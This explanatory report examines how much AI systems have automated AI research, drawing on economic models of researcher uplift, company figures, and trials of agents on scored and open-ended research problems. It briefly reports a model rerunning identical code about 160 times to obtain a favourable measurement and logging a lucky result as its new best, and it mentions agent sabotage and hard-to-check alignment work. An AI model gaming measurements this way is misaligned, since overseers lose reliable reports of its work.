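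The same measured speedup is therefore compatible with AI having replaced from 44% to 88% of her labour. The upper end is not believable, because it would mean that she could stop choosing questions and interpreting results, do nothing but code, and produce eight times as much research. The lower end is more plausible but probably too low, since researchers have some choice between thinking and testing.

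Whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1 matters most when AI becomes very fast. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the work that AI does not speed up limits the increase in a researcher's output to a factor of $(1-\beta)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$. When coding took half the time, this limit is 2× for fixed proportions and 4× for $\sigma = 0.5$. If $\sigma$ is 1 or above, faster coding alone could raise output indefinitely.

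Demirer and colleagues' value of 0.25, which fitted the effects of code completion on software development, would imply an uplift of 1.95× here, with 49% of the labour replaced. But they estimated how well extra code replaces the human effort of assembling and releasing software, and research may differ. Forethought's interviewees gave reasons for both a higher and a lower value. Much faster coding would let researchers test many more ideas in small experiments, which points to a higher value. But some methods work only at large scale, so small tests cannot always replace careful thought about which large experiment to run, which points to a lower value.

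The formula can also quantify METR's objection about easy tasks. AI made the translator 5× faster at short passages, and their share of her translation time rose from 10% to 50%. If she chose this split to maximise value, her elasticity is about 2.4 and her translation work is worth 1.54 times as much as before. This is well above the 1.09× she would gain by keeping her old workload, but far below 5×.

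### Labour replaced is not the automated fraction

In the running example, AI has replaced at least 44% of the researcher's labour, but the automated fraction is zero if she still works on every task. Suppose instead that AI completed half of her coding tasks on its own and gave no help with the other half. The automated fraction would be 25%, and with fixed proportions AI would also have replaced 25% of her labour. A laboratory in this second case would have a higher automated fraction but would have gained less so far.

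Forecasters need both quantities. The labour replaced determines how much more research a laboratory can do with its present staff, while the automated fraction is a better, though imperfect, guide to whether it could continue without them. Epoch AI notes that some tasks on its list, such as writing a memo to summarise findings, may be unnecessary if AI systems can share results in other ways. AI could also make progress by routes that do not resemble human research.

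AI companies publish figures that can be mistaken for one of these quantities. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

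The 80% is a share of the code Anthropic writes now, while $\beta$ and the labour replaced refer to the work people did before AI. Code per engineer at the company has risen eightfold since 2024, so an engineer who merged 100 lines a day then would merge 800 now. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's 2024 output. Claude or other tools may have written some of the 160 too, so the figures don't show whether people type more or less code than before. They also exclude the time engineers spend directing Claude and reviewing its code.

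### What the R&D Automation Index measures

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures work rather than lines of code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 (level 4), and Raj reports that more than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of the work.

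The levels describe who does what, not how long it takes, so to get from the index to labour, a forecaster has to assume how much human time each level still needs. The following example has 26% of the work at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below. It assumes that these shares reflect the time the work took before AI and that each kind of work remains necessary in fixed proportions. If work at level 4 needs a tenth of its former human time, work at level 3 needs half, and the rest needs all of it, AI has replaced 55% of the labour. If level 4 still needs half the time and level 3 nine-tenths, AI has replaced 19%. Both sets of time assumptions are invented but fit the published definitions.

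The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August is similarly hard to interpret. If a lot of work was already close to level 4, a small improvement could have moved it to level 4 without saving much extra time. Internal records also cover the company's current work, including work it took on because AI made it easier. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and subjectivity is a bigger problem when a company's models rate their own contribution. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

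The number of agents running is an even worse measure of the share of labour replaced. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. But an agent may be waiting for a program to finish, repeating another agent's work, or pursuing an idea that no human researcher would have had time for.

### Other measurements that laboratories could make

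*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated research, how quickly AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several metrics, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and how many defects reviewers miss, mainly concern oversight. Others could help estimate the labour replaced or the automated fraction.

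The most direct method is an experiment that gives the same research tasks to people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. Comparing the time people need with and without AI gives the task speedup. If AI alone does as well as people working with it, the task is a candidate for the automated fraction. Chan and colleagues warn that the results depend on the participants' expertise, how the experimenters let people work with AI, and the choice of tasks. Clearly specified work favours AI alone, while long and ambiguous projects favour collaboration.

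They also propose that companies list which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. Such a list would limit the automated fraction in practice, because a task still requires human work if someone must approve the result. It would not show how often the systems use their permissions or how well they perform.

Three metrics use figures that companies already have in some form.

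| Metric | Sign of automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | A growing laboratory may hire more people even as AI replaces labour |
| How compute is divided among research activities | More compute for running AI systems internally | AI systems may do extra work of little value |
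| Compute as a share of research spending | Compute costs rise relative to salaries | Larger experiments raise the share without any automation |

If a laboratory spends \$1 billion on salaries and \$2 billion on compute, compute is 67% of its spending. Doubling the compute budget to run larger experiments would raise that share to 80% without changing the work its researchers do. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together because none is reliable alone. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals.

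For the calculation in this section, the most useful of the 14 would be a record of how researchers spend their time, which software could collect automatically if staff accept the loss of privacy. It would supply $\beta$ if it began before the researchers used AI for the tasks in question, and it could also reveal $\sigma$. In the constant-elasticity formula, the share of time $s$ that a researcher spends on the faster tasks with AI satisfies

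$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, g^{\,\sigma - 1}.$$

If coding became eight times as fast and its share of the week fell from a half to a third, $\sigma$ would be two-thirds, the researcher uplift 2.37× and the labour replaced 58%. These estimates depend on an accurate figure for $g$ and on researchers dividing their time well, which they may not do if they misjudge how much AI helps them. Frontier laboratories have probably missed the chance to record how researchers spend an ordinary week without AI. They could still record the weeks before and after a new model arrives to estimate the additional labour that each model replaces.

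## What AI companies' internal figures imply about researcher output

Forecasters lack records of how researchers spend their time, so they have to use what the laboratories choose to publish. Anthropic has reported how much code its contributors merge and how productive its staff feel, and OpenAI has reported how heavily its researchers use agents. None of these figures measures researcher uplift. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code figure to estimate researcher uplift at about 2.5×.

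### Eight times as much code

Kwa interprets the code figure as the average number of lines merged per active contributor in the second quarter of 2026, divided by the same average for 2021–2024. An active contributor is anyone who wrote some of the company's code in the previous twelve months. Elsewhere, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 alone or as 2021–2025. Using 2024 alone makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until then. If the baseline is 2021–2025, the rise since 2024 would be more than eightfold, because output was already climbing in 2025.

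Most of the increase is recent. The average was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, so its staff have less reason to inflate the count than engineers with a public target. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree.

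### How productive the staff feel

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. One in seven reported a gain of more than 100%, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

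The company considered the 50% figure roughly consistent with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The rise is only weak support for that figure, because the extra pull requests presumably include some of the 27% of Claude-assisted work that staff said they would otherwise have skipped.

About half of the answers came from people who responded to posts in the company's chat channels. The researchers got the rest by messaging 207 people directly, of whom 31% replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, and employees were assessing their employer's product without anonymity. On average, respondents reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more, but some spent much more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

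In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about 4× as much as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, so the answer is closer to uplift on old tasks than most self-reports are.

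Faster coding alone is unlikely to explain a 4× gain on the old workload. By Amdahl's law, coding would have had to fill at least three-quarters of the old week, unless AI also sped up much of the other work. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and developers have overestimated such gains before.

The 1.5× figure from August and the 4× figure from March can't be used to draw a trend line, because the first is an average across engineers and researchers, the second is a median for research teams, and they came from different questions.

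In its system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes another survey, of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that even these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. Staff can evidently feel several times as productive with a model they don't think could do a junior colleague's job.

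### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher's daily use of coding agents would have cost more than \$600 at customer prices, and more than \$7,000 for the heaviest-using tenth. The research organisation's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, and the two could be added together, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its former research labour. Nothing in the usage data supports valuing the two equally. An agent can write in minutes what takes a person a day, but it can also run all night on an approach that doesn't work. Over the previous six months, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level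 planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This count is closer to research output than running time is, but the company also had much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments without any help from AI. A count of experiments would also include those that weren't worth running. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview, after optimising a program, ran about 160 further experiments. Most reran identical code to obtain a favourable measurement, and the model recorded one lucky result as a new best.

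OpenAI reports that posts to a main internal channel for technical help have declined. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These changes may be better evidence about the rest of a researcher's week than OpenAI's more prominent observations. If agents now solve these problems, they also save researchers the wait for a colleague, which a measure of coding speed would miss.

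### From code output to researcher uplift

A forecaster who uses the substitution formula from the previous section needs $g$, the speedup per hour of coding, and no laboratory has published it. Kwa starts instead from $M$, the factor by which total code output has risen, which Anthropic has published. The two are related by

$$M = g \cdot \frac{s}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI and $s$ is the share they spend now. Someone who codes for as many hours as before, at eight times the speed, produces eight times the code. Someone who now codes for half as many hours must work at sixteen times the speed to produce the same amount.

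In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 1, so researchers keep the same share of time for coding. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up any of their other work. He also assumes, for the moment, that a new line of code is as good as an old one. The researcher uplift is then

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} = 2.83.$$

He takes $\beta = 0.5$ because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

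The same formula gives 2.83× for an eightfold coding speedup. With a known speedup, however, the answer could be anything from 1.78× to 8×, depending on how well extra code can replace other work. With a known output, it hardly depends on this at all. Kwa combines the equation for $M$ with the substitution formula, on the assumption that researchers divide their time as well as possible, and obtains

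$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

For each value of $\sigma$, he can then find the coding speedup that would produce eight times as much code, and the corresponding uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
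| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The implied gain in researcher output depends little on how well extra code substitutes for thinking, because two effects nearly cancel. If it is a poor substitute, researchers stop coding as soon as they have enough code and spend most of the week on other work. They can then produce eight times the code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If it is a good substitute, the extra code is more useful, but researchers code nearly all week, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount.

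This cancellation is an accident of the number eight. Write $L$ for $\ln M$. When $\sigma$ is close to 1, Kwa's result is that the logarithm of the uplift differs from its value at $\sigma = 1$ by approximately

$$(\sigma - 1)\,\beta\,(1-\beta)\,L\left(\frac{L}{2} - 1\right).$$

The last bracket is zero when $M = e^2$, or about 7.39. At $M = 8$ it is 0.04, so raising $\sigma$ by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%. If code output reached twenty times the baseline, the same method would give 3.4× for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 6.0× for $\sigma = 2$. The estimate will therefore become less dependable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

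The first rows of the table are hard to believe. With fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$), researchers could do at most twice as much research even if coding were instant, and so write at most twice as much code. At $\sigma = 0.3$, they would have to code 114 times as fast while spending only about an hour and a half of a forty-hour week coding. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast and takes up more than 17% of the week, so he concludes that $\sigma$ is at least 0.5.

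Someone confident that code can't easily replace thought could equally conclude that Anthropic's staff write more code than their research can use. Demirer and colleagues' results for code completion fitted best with $\sigma = 0.25$, which here would need a coding speedup of about 270×. The code count alone doesn't show which conclusion is right, because Kwa's bound on $\sigma$ depends on the assumption that researchers use their time well.

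The coding share affects the result much more than $\sigma$ does. Kwa sets it at a half but calls it substantially uncertain. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the uplift is $8^{0.3}$, or 1.87×, and AI replaces 46% of the labour. If they spent 70%, the uplift is 4.29× and AI replaces 77%, compared with 65% for an even split.

### Allowing for code that matters less

AI probably doesn't speed up all code equally. Anthropic's staff said in the 2025 survey and interviews that they handed throwaway research code to Claude but kept conceptually difficult work for themselves. If most of the additional lines are throwaway code, an eightfold increase in code means a less than eightfold increase in its value.

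Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27× speedup on low-stakes code means a 3× speedup on high-stakes code. He also assumes the two kinds are poor substitutes ($\sigma = 0.5$) and total coding time stays at half the week.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Researcher uplift |
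|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4× | 2.1× | 2.33× |
| 70% | 13.8× | 2.4× | 2.39× |
| 50% | 22.6× | 2.8× | 2.49× |
| 30% | 44.9× | 3.6× | 2.66× |
| 10% | about 139× | 5.2× | 3.08× |

With an even split, eight times as many lines are worth 6.2 times as much, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49. Kwa rejects the last row because nobody codes 139 times as fast, and he doubts that low-stakes code ever took more than 90% of coding time at a company that reviews so much code and runs so many large experiments. That leaves a range of 2.33× to 2.66×.

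Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His formula for the value of code is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the model. It uses the old time shares as weights in a way that implies researchers were dividing their time badly before AI, unless they split it evenly. Making the weights consistent changes the range to between 2.40× and 2.76×. The estimated uplift then rises with the low-stakes share instead of falling, but it still exceeds 2×.

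### Whether the extra lines are real output

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. To estimate how many more, Kwa compared the code of the ten developers in METR's early 2025 trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. His central estimate is that they added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Becker and colleagues had found no statistically significant difference in their own analysis of the trial. Kwa calls his estimate sketchy, and the models have changed a great deal since the trial.

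Dividing 8 by 1.83 to correct for wordiness leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84× to 2.08×, or 1.92× to 2.06× with consistent weights. This correction alone could lower the estimate to about 2×.

Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and he says newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. But he concedes that people who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it and remove the padding. A laboratory could test this with little effort by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of human-written and AI-written code, running tests to confirm that the programs still work, and comparing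 how much of each sample remains.

Some of the new code does new things that barely matter. At METR, people have generated a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Anthropic describes a more useful case: Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and evidently nobody had considered the errors worth that much work.

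The economic model already accounts for part of this drop in value. With half of time spent coding and $\sigma = 1$, an eightfold rise in output reduces the value of one more line to 35% of what it was before AI. Only code worth less than that needs a further discount. Kwa has in mind code that is 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code and that people write more than twenty times as fast as by hand. Its value has a floor, though, because most of his colleagues are less than 25 times as fast on such code. If it were worth less than a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code, they would do better to write ordinary code by hand.

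The estimate also fails if researchers spend time on code because they enjoy it. Suppose a researcher used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week. She now codes for 30 hours at 5.3 times her old speed, because she enjoys directing agents. She produces eight times as much code but does only half as much of everything else. By the formula for $\sigma = 1$, the value of her research has risen by a factor of $\sqrt{8 \times 0.5} = 2$, whereas Kwa's method would give 2.83. If she had kept to 20 hours of coding, it would have risen by more, a factor of 2.31. Kwa expects this problem to grow as the tools improve, unlike wordiness, which he thinks is closer to a constant factor.

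Other omissions make the estimate too low. If AI speeds up the rest of a researcher's work by even 1.3×, the estimate rises from 2.83× to 3.22×. Code output was also still rising during the quarter, and a simple extrapolation puts it above ten times the baseline by the end of June.

Based on this evidence, Kwa estimates that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is around 2.5× and probably above 2×. This is compatible with Anthropic's July 2026 statement that AI had not doubled the company's overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on compute.

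Others at METR disagree. In a comment Kwa includes, Nate Rush finds a 2× uplift plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5× and the argument fails. The table applies the simple formula, $U = M^\beta$, to his figure and the earlier ones.

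| Share of time coding before AI | Code output 8× | 4.4×, after allowing for wordiness | 2.5×, as Rush suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87× | 1.56× | 1.32× |
| 50% | 2.83× | 2.09× | 1.58× |
| 70% | 4.29× | 2.81× | 1.90× |

The share of labour replaced ranges from 24% at the top right to 77% at the bottom left. Rush may discount low-value code too heavily, because the formula already assumes that extra lines are worth less. But each of his two adjustments is modest, and together they bring the uplift below 2× even for researchers who used to spend most of the week coding.

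Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. If salespeople start merging code with Claude's help, they probably lower the average, so the figure understates the gain among engineers. If occasional contributors have stopped contributing, the average rises without anyone working faster. Kwa thinks a large shift of this kind is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that the eightfold figure is an average, although Anthropic attributes it to the typical engineer. Suppose all contributors started with equal output, and one in ten now merges 44 times as much code while the rest merge four times as much. Average output has risen eightfold, but taking the square root of each person's increase gives an average uplift of 2.46× instead of 2.83×, and the median contributor's uplift is only 2×. Usage at OpenAI is at least this uneven, with the heaviest tenth of researchers spending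 over eleven times the median. The people who merge the most code may also not be doing research. Kwa acknowledges that if the gains are concentrated in other jobs, Anthropic's research has sped up by less than his estimate.

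## Whether speedups on routine tasks carry over to frontier research

Like Kwa, any forecaster who measures the effect of AI on one kind of work and applies it to another faces the difficulty that the effect may differ between the two. She can adjust for the difference if she knows enough about both kinds of work. Most measured speedups are for coding, which is only part of AI research. In 2026 several groups tested AI systems directly on research problems, and the systems did much better on problems that came with a score to improve than on problems without one.

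### What transfer requires

The adjustment starts by dividing work into types. Let $g_k$ be the task speedup that a trial finds for type $k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of research time that type $k$ took before AI. If researchers keep the same mix of work, the earlier formula for fixed proportions gives a speedup of

$$S_{\text{research}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k q_k / g_k}.$$

This reweighting gives the right answer under three conditions:

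- Within each type of task, AI has the same effect in research as in the trial.
- The forecaster knows how much research time each type took before AI.
- No type of research work is missing from the trial.

Suppose AI makes routine tasks 2× as fast and hard tasks 1.05× as fast. In a trial where routine tasks account for 80% of the time without AI, the work takes 0.8/2 + 0.2/1.05 = 0.59 of the original time with AI, a speedup of 1.69×. If routine tasks account for only 30% of research time, research takes 0.3/2 + 0.7/1.05 = 0.82 of the original time, a speedup of 1.22×. A forecaster who applied the trial's 1.69× to research would conclude that AI had replaced 41% of the labour, when the true figure was 18%.

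The next table shows what happens to the 1.22× when one of the conditions fails. In the last two rows, research is 30% routine tasks, 50% hard tasks and 20% work of a kind the trial left out.

| What differs in research | True speedup |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.22× |
| AI speeds up routine research tasks by only 1.5× | 1.15× |
| Routine tasks take 50% of the time, not 30% | 1.38× |
| AI slows the missing work to 0.8× | 1.14× |
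| AI speeds up the missing work by 3× | 1.44× |

Reweighting also needs a separate effect for each type of task, and many studies publish only the overall one. An overall speedup of 1.69× could equally come from 2.5× on routine tasks and 0.74× on hard ones, in which case AI would slow research to 0.94× its speed without AI.

Even a trial that reports separate speedups for routine and hard tasks will usually measure the hard-task speedup imprecisely, because it includes few hard tasks. If that speedup could be anywhere from 0.85× to 1.3×, the trial's overall speedup would range only from 1.57× to 1.81×, but the estimated speedup for research would range from 1.03× to 1.45×. A trial can therefore measure the speedup on its own mix of tasks much more precisely than the speedup on research.

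### Tasks that look alike

A type of task has to be narrow enough for AI to have roughly the same effect on everything in it, and people are not good at seeing where the boundaries lie. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4, then a new model. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked about a quarter faster and produced work that graders rated much higher. In another exercise, consultants advised a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with about 65% of those with it.

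Both exercises were ordinary consulting work, so someone who had run only the product trial would have had little reason to expect the second result. But the researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and the boundary between what models can and cannot do has since moved. This is a problem for reweighting too, because a division into routine and hard tasks that fits one model may not fit the next.

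### Features of research that could change the effect

AI slowed the experts in METR's first trial when they worked on code they knew well, which is one reason to expect smaller gains at a frontier laboratory, where researchers are also experts. But the developers in the trial usually knew how to do the task before they started. A researcher may know her laboratory's code equally well and not know why a new training method fails. AI may help her more with that problem, because she is closer to a newcomer there.

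Much of what experts know is also not written down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in eight hours, because the human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor. The test tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

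An agent can sometimes find missing information itself. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. Claude could find the cause by testing because the relevant facts were in the running system. An agent could not use such tests to learn that a team tried an idea last year and dropped it for reasons nobody recorded.

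The length of a task matters most when an agent works alone, because its mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each hour's worth of work right 90% of the time and never recovers from an error. It will complete 43% of eight-hour tasks and fewer than 2% of forty-hour tasks. If a researcher checks each hour's worth and has the agent redo whatever is wrong, the agent can finish the forty-hour task with about 44 hours' worth of work, but the researcher has to make about 44 checks. Agents can therefore speed up research a lot even if long tasks keep the fraction they automate low.

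OpenAI's agents appear to rely on this kind of help, given how often its researchers have to intervene. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that works under human direction on research tasks that people have clearly defined, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Some tasks are much harder to check than others. A developer can run a program's tests in minutes, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model is honest may have no test that she trusts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is mainly concerned that research on making AI systems behave as intended includes many tasks that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor the people supervising them notice. In a productivity study, such errors would make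 AI look better, because the work would be finished quickly and seem good.

### Research problems with a score

Problems that a program can score are the easiest to give to an agent. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3×. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

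The 52× figure measures how much faster the code runs, so it isn't a task speedup for the person who would otherwise have improved it. Anthropic doesn't report how long a person would need to reach 52×, or whether a person could. It also warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speedup in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

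Agents achieved much less on code that people had already spent two years improving. METR (2026) had suggested in April that public contests could provide evidence about AI research, because agents can be compared with a long record of human progress. In one such contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

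In July, METR (2026) published a study in which it gave six AI models the code from record 78 and up to \$10,000 each for running costs and experiments. The aim was to find each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

To estimate the labour cost of human improvements, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors. Six of their records took about 140 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total. METR combined this with a model's estimates for the other records and estimated that each 1% improvement takes 16 hours, or about \$2,500 of labour.

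The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation and disappeared when METR timed the code again. GPT-5.5 made the code about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly the gain from one or two human records. Opus 4.8 had the highest expenditure horizon, at \$3,300. METR estimates that people had put about \$250,000 of labour into the contest.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement costs people \$1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to \$120, and if it costs \$10,000, the horizon rises to about \$14,000. The \$2,500 estimate excludes the time of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. METR also counted computing costs for the agents but not for people. Its agents ran experiments wastefully, but METR thinks a more economical set-up would probably not have raised their largest improvement.

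The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He would have rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that stopped training part of the network just before it reached the target.

METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples: an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and it finds them cheaply. After that, spending more on the same agent achieves little, while people continue to find other improvements. If this is right, a 52× result on fresh code and a 1.5% result on heavily optimised code are compatible, even ignoring the difference between the models. A frontier laboratory has both kinds of code, since people have worked on its main training program for years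 but probably haven't optimised an experiment written last week.

METR's study also has two large gaps. It did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. It also compared people with agents working alone, so its results don't show how much faster the contributors would be with an agent's help.

Agents did better in safety research, on problems where the score left more room for improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received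 a score on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. The best method for each behaviour also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

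The people had one attempt and could not improve their method after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Taking the best score favours the agents further, because some scores are high by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

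In a second experiment, which bears more directly on human judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas did not improve the results. On problems like these, a poor first idea may do little harm because the agents can soon tell from the score that it is poor. But the agents had read the same literature survey in both sets of runs, and they could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

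Anthropic reports an even larger difference on the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about \$18,000 of computing. People had again chosen the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

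### Research problems without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that came without a score. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, without any hint of the answer, and the original researchers then reviewed what it wrote. One question was whether a model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

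The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, \$3,000 for running costs, additional money for GPUs and full internet access. They did all the engineering without help, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix.

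The research itself was poor. On the conference's 1-to-6 scale, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started well, with ideas that resembled the researchers' own early approaches, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

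Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither then looked for a better approach, although both finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the original software had caused the mistakes. This agent did better in finding a real dataset to test its ideas on, but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, though in the opposite direction, spending the full \$3,000 in just over two days.

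Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they released the reviews, and the complaints in them are specific enough that bias is unlikely to fully explain the low scores.

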